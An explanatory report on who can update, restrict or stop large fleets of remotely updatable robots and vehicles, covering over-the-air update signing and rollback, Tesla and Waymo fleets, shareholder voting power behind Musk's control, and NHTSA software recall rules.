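# Who Holds Override Authority over Large Fleets of Remotely Updatable Robots and Vehicles

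## What does it mean to control a fleet of updatable robots?

The maker of a modern car, driverless taxi or humanoid robot can replace the machine's software after it leaves the factory. Engineers call a software change sent over a wireless network an over-the-air update. The obvious use is repair, since a download is quicker and cheaper than a visit to a mechanic. *ScalOTA* (Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo, 2023), which presents a design for a vehicle update system, puts the number of vehicles that carmakers recalled for repair in 2021 at 35 million.

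A company can also use the wireless link to add or remove features, change where a machine may go, or stop it. A fleet is all the machines that one organisation can reach this way, whoever owns them. Override authority is the power to change, restrict or stop those machines against the wishes of the people using them, or to forbid somebody else from doing so. Several parties usually share this power unevenly. A company's engineers may be able to do something that the law forbids, and an official may have the right to order a stop but no way to carry it out.

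### From an engineer's change to a moving machine

Suppose an engineer at a robotaxi company rewrites the rule that keeps a car out of coned-off lanes. The company's build system turns the new code into a package that the car's computers can run. Mainstream cars carry more than 100 million lines of code, according to an estimate cited by Shoker and colleagues. Many different suppliers write that code, and it is spread over dozens of small control computers. The package therefore needs a manifest, a list of the software versions and hardware that belong together. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on robotics, shows why with the example of laboratory robots that open vials. If a newly trained model is installed on a robot that still uses the old units for its movements, a useful correction can turn into an unintended motion.

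Engineers first test an update off the road by replaying recorded drives, running simulations, and then connecting the real onboard computer to a simulated car. Someone at the company must then approve the release. The company's own rules determine who that is and whether a safety team can refuse. Where the law requires it, a public authority must also approve the change.

Then comes signing. The company computes a short fingerprint of the package and combines it with a signing key, which is a secret number, to produce a signature. Every car holds a matching public number that can confirm a signature but cannot create one. If anyone alters a single character of the package, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. It is no evidence that the code is safe, or that the person at the keyboard had permission, which is why so much of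 the argument about fleets comes down to who can use the key. (Some designs split that power among several holders.)

A careful company sends the package to a few machines first. In the vial-robot case, a small group of robots runs supervised trials while others stay on the old version for comparison. The engineers set the pass marks beforehand and read the results separately for each hardware version, because the fleet's average can improve even if one type of gripper gets worse.

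Cars can be slow to download updates. Shoker and colleagues reported in 2023 that a car can download only while the ignition is on, and often only in park. They also reported that a car may be in use for just an hour a day, and that an update of more than a gigabyte could take a week over the mobile network. A robotaxi that returns to a depot can presumably download updates faster.

In a typical car, one main computer connects to the outside, checks the update package, and passes its parts to the other control units. A genuine signature is not enough, because an attacker can resend an old package that was correctly signed at the time and so keep the car on a version with a known security hole. The car also has to confirm that the package is newer than the software it already runs, that no piece is missing, and that everything fits its hardware. Installation usually waits until the car is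 parked. Once the computers restart, the engineer's new rule governs how the car brakes and changes lanes on the next trip.

If the change goes wrong, the company can attempt a rollback, a return to the previous version. In the rollback that *Physical AI* describes, the company stops further release and takes the affected robots off the work schedule. Each robot keeps hold of its load and comes to a safe stop if it can. Staff restore the older version, recheck the calibration and run a physical test before the robot goes back to work. Some low-level software cannot be rolled back without a separate recovery procedure. A rollback repairs only software, so it cannot recover a sample that the robot has spilled.

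Remote commands bypass this chain. They trigger functions the machine already has, such as pulling over or refusing to start. They need no new package, so they can arrive in seconds, and they skip the testing and staging described above. A company could have strict controls on its updates but very loose ones on who may send a stop command.

### Four separate powers

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for authorising robots site by site, criticises the robotics industry for assuming that a robot is allowed to do a task because it is able to. The same confusion affects discussion of the people and companies who command robots. It helps to consider four powers separately, asking who has the technical ability to use each one and who has the legal right.

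The ability to send an update belongs to whoever can produce a valid signature and reach the servers that distribute packages. The right to send one comes from the maker's contract with the owner and, in many countries, from a regulator. A maker can have the ability without the right. Tesla, the American carmaker, began sending version 15 of its driver-assistance software to cars in North America on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's annual meeting. Tesla can also reach its cars in China, but it was still waiting for permission to offer its full driver-assistance system there. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped to get it in December.

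**Disabling machines.** Remote disablement means sending a command that stops a machine, keeps it from starting or removes one of its functions. Anyone with access to the command system can do this, but whether they have the right to depends on contract, property and criminal law. In practice, they can also leave a stopped machine where it is. Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and the company planned to sell a few to private buyers in December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders that Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do so is unfinished. Until Tesla finishes it, owners will need the company's help to move a stuck car, even though they have the right to move it themselves.

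**Setting behaviour policy.** Behaviour policy is the set of software rules that fix what a machine will and will not do, such as where it may drive or whose orders it accepts. On 11 November 2026, for example, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department had the right to give that order but could not change the cars' software. Waymo could, and it went further than the order. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California department has no authority. An earlier restriction,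 in May, had led to corrective changes, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones. So a regulator can order a change in behaviour and still depend on the company's engineers to make it.

**Blocking any of these.** A veto can be official, as when a regulator withholds approval or a court forbids a release. It can also be practical, because stopping an update at any one step is enough. Shoker and colleagues consider, among others, an attacker who drops, delays or replays packages on their way to the car. This attacker has no official veto but could keep a safety repair from reaching cars that need it. An owner who seldom drives may do the same by accident.

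### Who might hold these powers

Eight kinds of holder recur in disputes about fleets.

| Holder | What it can do directly | What its right rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Sign and send updates, send commands, write behaviour policy | Contract with the buyer, within safety law |
| Controlling shareholder | Nothing inside the machine; elects the directors, who choose the managers | Company law and the company's charter |
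| Operator | Dispatch, park and withdraw machines, often with the maker's tools | Permit, and contract with the maker |
| Owner | Switch the machine off, keep it offline, sell it | Title |
| Regulator | Usually nothing inside the machine; grants, limits or suspends permission | Statute |
| Court | Order any party within its reach to act or to refrain | Jurisdiction |
| Software supplier | Write, and sometimes sign, the code for particular parts | Supply contract |
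| Intruder | Whatever a stolen key, a stolen account or a flaw allows | Nothing |

One company often fills several of these rows. Waymo writes the driving software and operates the taxi service, but it buys its vehicles from other manufacturers and fits them with its own computers and sensors. Alphabet shares ownership of Waymo with outside investors, who joined a $16 billion funding round in February 2026, and in October Waymo borrowed $5 billion from a group of lenders (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Tesla is both maker and operator of the Cybercabs in its taxi service. When it sells a Cybercab to a private buyer, the buyer owns the car but Tesla keeps the update channel.

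A controlling shareholder has more power over a fleet than this table may suggest. Shares don't come with a password, but someone who can replace the board can eventually replace everyone who holds a key. Musk's remarks about keeping influence over a future "robot army" were about his votes in Tesla.

### Why a fleet differs from a single machine

If a robotaxi misreads roadworks because of its software, every other car on that version is liable to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads them endangers only one stretch of road. This is why four cars' errors in California could take a whole company's driverless service off the freeways. One good repair also reaches every car, while there is no comparable way to retrain all the human drivers in a state over a weekend.

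One person's decision to release an update, or to restrict or stop the machines, can affect thousands of them before anyone outside the company hears about it. A fault in a shared system can also stop many vehicles without anyone deciding to stop them, as in the robotaxi outage in Wuhan, China.

Stopping the whole fleet can also be dangerous. *Physical AI* points out that a robot that halts may obstruct another or drop its share of a load they were carrying together. A car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard, and a fleet-wide stop creates that hazard on many streets at once.

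Updates also weaken the evidence outsiders use to judge a fleet. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that firm conclusions are hard to draw because the company's software and vehicles change constantly. The system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Eide and Holt describe the same problem for robots, which can pass an assessment and then change through remote updates, learning on site, or fleet learning, in which many machines' experience feeds into software that all of them receive. They propose allowing less autonomy to robots that learn continuously than to robots whose software stays frozen between checks. Their proposed numbers have no field evidence yet,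 but any regulator who approves a machine once and does not reassess it faces the problem they describe.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo says it gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and more than half a million by November. Official data support the order of magnitude. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used filings with the state's utilities regulator and found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week in California alone. Waymo's fleet had only about 4,000 cars in October. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plans.

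Tesla said on 3 December 2026 that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas, but nobody outside the company has audited that figure. Its robotaxi service then covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, 刘 reported. Customers' cars make up a much larger Tesla fleet. About 1.7 million people worldwide pay for the driver-assistance software, and each new version can change how their cars drive.

Estimates of how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three figures: 19,100 worldwide from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 worldwide from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone from a Chinese industry alliance. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's estimate of nearly 25,000 worldwide. *China's H1 humanoid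 robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) relays another Chinese industry body's claim, from a conference in Beijing, of more than 40,000 from China. The two highest figures come from bodies that promote the industry, so the range from 19,000 to 25,000 looks safer. Counterpoint has since added more than 16,000 for the third quarter, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, which brings its total for the year to over 38,000.

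A robot that has shipped may not be working or online. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were actually working, and that most of the rest went to entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats his estimate from a Bloomberg interview. It is one executive's guess, but it fits the accounts of Agility Robotics, an American maker that sold no robots in the first half of 2026. The largest single producer, AgiBot of China, says it had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about five times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet, but the comparison overstates how many robots AgiBot can update, because a robot in storage or away from any network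 can't receive updates.

Tesla's plans for Optimus, its humanoid robot, are still mostly targets. Musk expects production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and first deliveries to outside customers around the end of that year. The production line in Fremont, California, has started up with a long-run target of a million robots a year, but Musk did not say it would reach that rate in 2027. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Tesla has reported no revenue from Optimus so far. Musk's dates warrant some skepticism. In January 2026 he expected Chinese approval for the driver-assistance software in February, and in December he was still hoping for it.

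## Who controls the company that sends the updates?

Shareholders elect the company's directors but do not vote on software. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him. The chief executive chooses the people who run engineering, and they decide who may approve a release and who may use the signing key. An update takes days, but a shareholder who dislikes it has to work back through all of these appointments, which can take years.

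Tesla is the most useful case because Musk has said openly why he wants votes there, and because its fleet is very large. *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), the Tesla board's campaign page for its latest shareholder meeting, says the company has delivered more than 10 million vehicles.

### What shareholders can and cannot decide

Company law and a company's charter, its founding document, reserve a few decisions for shareholders. They elect the directors and must normally approve any change to the charter or any merger that would absorb the company. They can also amend the bylaws, the company's internal rules, though boards can usually do that too. On some other matters, such as executive pay, shareholders cast advisory votes that the board can ignore.

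Tesla's ballot of 3 December 2026 had only three items: new three-year terms for Musk, JB Straubel and the board's chair, Robyn Denholm; an advisory vote on executive pay; and the choice of auditor (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*).

A shareholder who wanted a vote on a particular update would probably never get one. American securities rules let a company exclude a shareholder proposal that deals with its ordinary business or would micromanage the company. Fortune (2025) reported on a Tesla investor named Butera, who proposed a policy on executives' political activity and met the objection that this was "micro-management". His proposal was not among the fourteen items that shareholders voted on in November 2025. A proposal about the release date of a driver-assistance update would surely face the same objection, because it concerns a finer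 detail of how the company is run.

Getting a proposal onto the ballot may not help shareholders much either. At that November meeting, one proposal asked the board to authorise an investment in xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), a report from a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends how large investors should vote), opposed it as "Not a matter that should be determined by shareholders". Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reports 1.06 billion votes for, 916.3 million against and more than 473 million abstentions. Tesla's bylaws treat an abstention as a vote against, so the proposal got about 43% and failed, despite having more supporters than opponents. The vote was only advisory, so the board could invest without shareholder approval, and in January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it was putting about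 $2 billion into xAI.

Shareholders have also won a vote without getting the change they wanted. They backed a proposal to elect every director every year, against the board's advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. But the board said in its 2026 proxy statement, the document that sets out the ballot, that it would not bring back a proposal to end directors' staggered terms.

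Staggered terms slow any attempt to replace the board. Tesla's April 2026 *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report, lists nine directors in three groups of three, with terms ending in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Shareholders have now re-elected the 2026 group until 2029. Opponents who won every seat from now on would hold three seats after the 2027 meeting and would not have the five seats needed for a majority until the 2028 meeting. They could try to call a special meeting sooner, but Glass Lewis records that this takes half of all the voting power, and acting in writing without a meeting takes all of it.

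The board can move much faster, since five of its nine directors could dismiss Musk as chief executive in an afternoon. Two of the nine are Musk and his brother Kimbal, so in practice it would take five of the other seven. Glass Lewis counted 56% of the directors, or five of nine, as independent in October 2025. Ira Ehrenpreis, whom Tesla treats as independent, joined the board of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. Lambert points out that Ehrenpreis also chairs Tesla's pay and governance committees.

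A board could also reserve some fleet decisions for itself, such as any command that would stop every car at once. Some reformers would add an independent safety director to the board or give the government a special share in the company.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

Directors owe their company duties of care and loyalty. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, have derived a duty of oversight from the duty of loyalty. As the Delaware Court of Chancery described it in the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must not ignore its warnings.

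For two decades plaintiffs hardly ever succeeded on this ground. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries sue over a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and its board had no process for hearing about food safety. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes.

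Driving software is about as important to a robotaxi company as food safety was to Blue Bell. On the same reasoning, its directors would need regular reports on faulty updates, misuse of signing keys and fleet-wide stops. They would have to try in good faith to stay informed, but their decisions would not have to be right. Tesla's filing lists four board committees, which cover audit, compensation, nominations and governance, and disclosure controls. None has vehicle software or robot safety in its name. Some directors may still follow the subject, and Glass Lewis credits the board with overseeing cybersecurity. But the lack of a food-safety committee was one of the facts that counted against Blue Bell's board.

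However, Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package. In Glass Lewis's account of the case, a shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued in June 2018, arguing that the directors had breached their duties by approving an award worth up to $55.8 billion. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick rescinded the award in January 2024. Shareholders then ratified it, with about 72% of the voting shares not owned by Musk or his brother in favor, but in December she refused to change her ruling. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package a year later.

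Tornetta, who owned nine shares, could not have brought his case in Texas as a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. A 2025 Texas law lets a company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing such a suit, and Tesla's board chose 3%. That is about 113 million of the 3.75 billion shares Tesla reported in January 2026. In Glass Lewis's list of October 2025, only Musk, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held at least 3%. The last three mostly run index funds, and managers of such funds seldom sue the companies they hold. Smaller investors can pool their shares to reach the threshold, but they would need tens of billions of dollars' worth.

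The same law makes such a case harder to win. A plaintiff must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act outside the company's powers. A claim that directors were merely careless about who could stop the fleet would fail.

PRI's *Amend the Bylaws To Repeal 3% Derivative Suit Ownership Threshold*, from an investor network's database of shareholder resolutions, calls the derivative suit the last resort for enforcing directors' duties and says that Tesla has shielded its board from almost all accountability. The board has defended its move by saying that Texas offers a more predictable framework, in which it can hear from people with "actual stakes" in Tesla's future. A shareholder letter of October 2025, republished by FinancialReports, quotes that defence and finds it hard to reconcile with the board's opposition to giving shareholders a say on new limits. The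 3% rule applies only to suits on the company's behalf, so regulators and people injured by a car can still act.

Another Texas law lets Tesla make it harder for shareholders to submit proposals. Under the federal rule, an investor needs only $2,000 of shares, held for three years. As You Sow's *Tesla Inc* (2025), a resolution published by a shareholder advocacy group, says Tesla may now instead require a holding of 3% or $1 million, plus an effort to solicit support from 67% of shareholders. Many funds could meet the $1 million threshold, but canvassing two thirds of Tesla's shareholders would be harder because the company has so many small investors. The board can adopt these terms without a shareholder vote, and in November 2025 shareholders rejected proposals that would have required their approval first. No shareholder proposal reached the 2026 ballot, but Lambert gives no reason, and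 this may be unrelated to the Texas law.

### Musk asks for "strong influence"

On 22 October 2025, two weeks before shareholders voted on a new pay award for him, Musk explained on Tesla's quarterly call why he wanted more shares. If he built an "enormous robot army" of Optimus robots, he asked, "can I just be ousted at some point in the future?" He said he wanted "Not control but a strong influence". Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*, an article very hostile to Musk, includes the transcript. Musk had also given a figure of about 25% of the votes, which he described as "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

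Musk's Tesla stock award consisted of about 423.7 million restricted shares in 12 blocks, potentially worth about $1 trillion. He earns each block and its votes by meeting targets for Tesla's market value and operations. The operational targets include selling a million robots and having a million robotaxis in service, so his votes would grow with the fleet. If he earned every block, he would hold about 29% of the votes, according to board documents cited in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026).

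Denholm made the board's case in a letter to shareholders on 27 October. She called the vote a "critical inflection point" and warned that Tesla could lose a great deal of value without the award (Smith, 2025, *Tesla board chair begs shareholders to green-light Elon Musk’s $1 trillion pay*). Supporters argue that Tesla's worth depends on Musk, and that he gets the shares only if other shareholders become richer first.

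Musk argued instead that index funds follow the advice of two proxy advisers, Glass Lewis and ISS, and that the advisers therefore control companies in which index funds hold enough shares. He called the advisers "corporate terrorists". Four large index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Geode, together held about 19.1% of Tesla in October 2025. Glass Lewis put Musk's interest at 15.3%, so the four could outvote him if they all followed the same advice.

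Glass Lewis recommended a vote against the award, calling it "Excessively dilutive", because the new shares would reduce other shareholders' stakes and voting power. ISS also opposed it, as did Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and held 1.1% of Tesla. The fund said it valued what Musk had built but objected to the award's size, the dilution, and the lack of protection against Tesla's dependence on one person. The board mainly argued that losing Musk would be very damaging, but that risk is also a reason to prepare for his departure, as the fund's last objection implies.

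The objection most relevant to the fleet came from Electrek, which argued that anyone who commands an army has to be removable. Musk accepted that in principle when he said that shareholders should be able to fire him, but he disputed how hard it should be. He worried that shareholders would remove a sound leader on bad advice, while his critics worry more about being stuck with an unsound one. A larger block of votes makes whoever holds it harder to remove, whether that leader is sound or unsound.

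On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved the award with more than 75% of the votes cast, although both advisers had opposed it. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the advisers control Tesla.

### How 19.9% becomes a veto

Tesla has one class of shares, with one vote each, but some changes to its rules need a supermajority, which Glass Lewis defines as at least two thirds of all outstanding shares. PRI's *Amend Article X of the Bylaws at Tesla Motors* gives the same threshold for changing certain important bylaws, including the bylaw that sets the threshold.

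At the November 2025 meeting, the board itself proposed dropping the supermajority rules. According to Lambert, holders of 73.6% of outstanding shares took part, and holders of 39.4% voted yes. The yes votes made up about 53.5% of participating shares (39.4 ÷ 73.6), but the proposal needed 66.7% of outstanding shares, which at that turnout meant about 90.6% of participating shares (66.7 ÷ 73.6). Electrek (2025) noted that similar proposals had won majorities before but had never reached a supermajority.

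Even if Musk voted no, his 15.3% did not decide the result, because switching it to yes would have raised the total to only 54.7%, short of what the proposal needed. Unvoted shares, more than a quarter of the total, mattered more. At that turnout, any holder with about 7% could have blocked the change alone, and Vanguard had 7.6%.

His position has since become stronger, because his share of the votes rose to about 19.9% in June 2026. According to an article republished by Webull, his stake is an estimated 20%, and the new shares carried votes immediately even though they do not fully vest until January 2028. They can't have come from the 2025 award, because he has not met any of its targets. If he now voted against dropping the supermajority rules, the change could pass only if at least 86.6% of all shares took part and every other voter said yes. It could not pass at the 2025 turnout.

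The table below extends this to larger stakes, including the 25% Musk has said he wants and the 29% the full award would give him. The middle column shows how many of the other voters it would take to defeat him in a director election at the 2025 turnout, assuming he votes all his shares and nobody abstains.

| Musk's share of all votes | Share of other voters needed to defeat him | Lowest turnout at which a two-thirds change could pass against him |
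|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 63% | 82.0% |
| 19.9% | 69% | 86.6% |
| 25% | 76% | 91.7% |
| 29% | 83% | 95.7% |

"Strong influence" describes his position fairly well. Other shareholders can still vote him off the board, but only if more than two thirds of those who normally vote support his removal. They have almost no chance of changing the two-thirds rules over his objection.

### A standing vote for the board

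Tesla has found a way to collect votes for its board's recommendations from some shares that would otherwise go unvoted. On 29 September 2026, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, cleared a programme that lets small investors give a standing instruction to vote with the board. According to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026), an investor signs up once, and the system then votes their shares as the board recommends at every meeting. It casts the votes as soon as Tesla files its final proxy statement, before shareholders receive the document.

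The programme has no option to vote against the board or to follow anyone else's advice. Investors can choose whether it covers every vote or excludes contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or sale that needs a shareholder vote. They can override any single vote or leave the programme at no cost, and they get a reminder at least once a year.

ExxonMobil obtained a similar clearance in September 2025. The law firm Skadden said the oil company wanted to raise the historically low turnout among small shareholders. Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood, said that Tesla's version "empowers retail investors". Shareholders sign up voluntarily, and many probably already agree with the board.

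The programme could still have a large effect on close votes. Suppose it brought in votes from 10% of all Tesla shares, none of which would otherwise have been voted. A board-recommended merger that needed half of all outstanding shares would gain up to 10 points. A shareholder proposal that the board opposed would need 41.8% of outstanding shares for a majority, up from 36.8%, because turnout would rise from 73.6% to 83.6%. Nobody has published enrolment figures that would show whether 10% is realistic.

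At the meeting on 3 December 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk, Denholm and Straubel and approved the 2025 executive pay. The board had argued for continuity during rapid technological change. Musk's 2025 pay appears in the accounts as $158.36 billion, but IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026) notes that this is the accounting value of awards that depend on future targets, and that he had realised nothing. The pay vote was advisory and did not approve a new award (李, *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*, 2026). Shareholders did not vote that day on a merger with SpaceX, the question many of them cared about most.

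### SpaceX and the merger that failed

Musk already has the control at SpaceX that he said he didn't want at Tesla. SpaceX went public in June 2026 with supervoting shares that carry ten votes each. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* that Musk owns about 45% of the company and controls more than 80% of its votes. Mullick puts his share of the votes at about 85%.

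If one person holds a fraction *f* of a company's shares, all with ten votes each, and every other share carries one, that person has 10*f* ÷ (1 + 9*f*) of the votes. This is a majority once *f* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. A 45% holding would carry 89% of the votes. Musk's actual percentage of the votes is a little lower, presumably because other people hold some ten-vote shares or some of his own carry fewer votes.

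At either reported figure, Musk can decide every election of directors at SpaceX, and therefore whether anyone removes him. Mullick, summarising a Reuters analysis, explains that SpaceX gave him the voting rights on his award shares at the start, although he cannot claim their economic value until he meets targets such as a colony of a million people on Mars. At Tesla, he must meet its targets before he gets the votes on his award shares.

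Analysts at the bank Barclays estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla at the market values of early November 2026, Musk, who is in charge of Tesla's fleet, would own about 37% of the combined company and control 56% of its votes, so other shareholders could not outvote him. He would have had this majority without delivering any of the robots or robotaxis that his Tesla pay award requires. If Tesla changed hands, the award also allowed him to earn shares based on market value alone, but only if Tesla was worth at least $2 trillion. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told Reuters that the pay was a distraction from the real issue, control.

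Musk needed other Tesla shareholders' support for a deal with SpaceX. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reported that a deal would need votes from holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, with unvoted shares counted in the total. If Musk's 19.9% counted towards that majority, he would still need another 30.1%, or about 56% of the other shares voted at the 2025 turnout. Musk called the requirement "quite a high hurdle".

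The deal never reached a vote. Each board had set up a special committee of directors to negotiate and had excluded Musk because he was on both sides. Denholm led Tesla's committee. On 3 December she told shareholders that it was making progress, and CNBC's sources expected an announcement by Christmas. On 7 December the companies ended the talks because they could not agree on terms, mainly on what each company was worth. Tesla's shares fell more than 11% that morning. Dan Ives, an analyst who had expected the deal to go through, thought that Tesla's shareholders needed a price above $475 a share and that SpaceX's board could not offer it.

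The committees disagreed about price, and there is no sign that either objected to putting so many votes, or so many machines, under one person. Many failed mergers have later gone through after a higher bid. But the result shows a difference between Musk's two companies. According to 李, SpaceX had said that any deal needed Musk's approval, so he could have stopped the merger there, but he could not push it through at Tesla.

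### Alphabet and Boston Dynamics

Alphabet, Waymo's majority owner, has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares, and Alphabet's annual filings have for years shown them with slightly more than half of all votes. If they agree, they can choose Alphabet's whole board and, through it, the people who run Waymo. Other shareholders regularly propose giving every share one vote, but the founders' votes regularly defeat these proposals.

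Page and Brin have more voting power at Alphabet than Musk has at Tesla, but less direct control over the cars. Both sit on Alphabet's board, but neither is chief executive of Alphabet or Waymo, so an order from them to stop the cars would have to go through managers, who could at least argue. Musk is Tesla's chief executive and gives orders to its engineers directly. That direct authority probably matters more for a sudden decision, while votes would settle a long dispute over who should be in charge. Waymo's outside investors may have contractual rights of their own, but as minority holders they cannot outvote Alphabet.

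Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Atlas, is privately held. Hyundai Motor Group of South Korea took control in June 2021, when three of its companies bought 60% and the group's chairman, Chung Euisun, personally bought another 20%. The seller, the Japanese investor SoftBank, kept 20%. Those proportions have shifted as the group has put in more capital. Investors in the three Hyundai companies can vote on those companies' directors but have no direct vote on who runs Boston Dynamics. Its owners could replace the management without a proxy statement or a public vote count.

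Hyundai also plans to use Atlas robots in its own car factories, starting with its Georgia plant in 2028. The group would then control the robots' maker and also operate the robots. If the maker and the operator disagreed about an update, the same chairman would have authority over both.

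## When does a software update count as a safety recall?

In the United States, a software update counts as a recall when it fixes a safety problem that the carmaker has a legal duty to report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand that a carmaker fix a problem, but it doesn't approve updates beforehand or send them. The carmaker is usually the first to judge whether a problem is serious enough to report, and by then it has often sent the fix.

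### What a maker has to do

NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and rear cameras. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA can check their work afterwards. In Europe, a public authority has to approve a design before sale. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, having certified that they met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of that certification the same day. The agency is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls.

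The certificate covers the car as built. A later update needs no new certificate, so the duty to recall is the main check on updates. According to *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, a legal analysis by Bryant Walker Smith published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a maker must report and then correct a vehicle that fails to meet a specific standard or poses an unreasonable risk to safety in some other way.

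Once a maker determines that it has such a problem, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must also notify owners by post. The maker designs the remedy itself, but must provide it free of charge and report every quarter how many vehicles it has fixed.

Tesla followed these steps in spring 2026, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026). On 10 April, an engineering car running a new software version was slow to show its rear camera image. Tesla stopped releasing that version the same day and sent customers a corrected one on 11 April. Its engineers then spent two weeks working out which cars had the fault. If a driver shifted into reverse just after the car woke up, the image could be missing for up to 11 seconds, which violated the federal standard on rear visibility. Tesla decided on 27 April that it had to conduct a recall and filed its report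 five working days later, on 4 May.

The recall covered 218,868 cars. More than 99.92% of them had installed the fix by the time Tesla filed, leaving at most about 175 without it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It planned to post letters to owners on 3 July, nearly 12 weeks after it released the corrected software. Tesla needed nobody's permission to release either the update that caused the fault or the one that fixed it.

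Software recalls tend to reach far more cars than workshop recalls. The table compares the camera recall with three other Tesla recalls, using completion figures from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026).

| Problem | Cars recalled | Share fixed | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear camera image missing (software) | 218,868 | over 99.92% | May 2026 |
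| Autopilot controls too weak (software) | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | end of 2025 |
| Unlatched hood not detected (software) | 1,849,638 | 99.3% | mid-2026 |
| Air bag may tear (hardware) | 487 | 74.9% | mid-2026 |

A software update can't replace an air bag, and about a quarter of the cars in Tesla's air-bag recall still had the old one some 17 months after the company began notifying owners. The recall covered very few cars, so that share is only a rough guide.

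### What NHTSA can order and what it must prove

If a maker doesn't report a problem, NHTSA can investigate. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants it. If investigators find a safety defect and the maker still refuses to conduct a recall, an agency panel considers whether to force one, as E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains. NHTSA must give the maker a chance to respond before ordering it to notify owners and remedy the defect. It can order further action if the remedy is inadequate. Fines for a related series of violations can exceed $130 million.

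The maker can contest the order in court, where the government has to prove its case afresh. In a 1975 case about the wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use. Normal use includes misuse that the maker should foresee. A record of failures can be enough to prove a defect, without the government identifying the engineering cause. The government must also show that the failures create an unreasonable risk.

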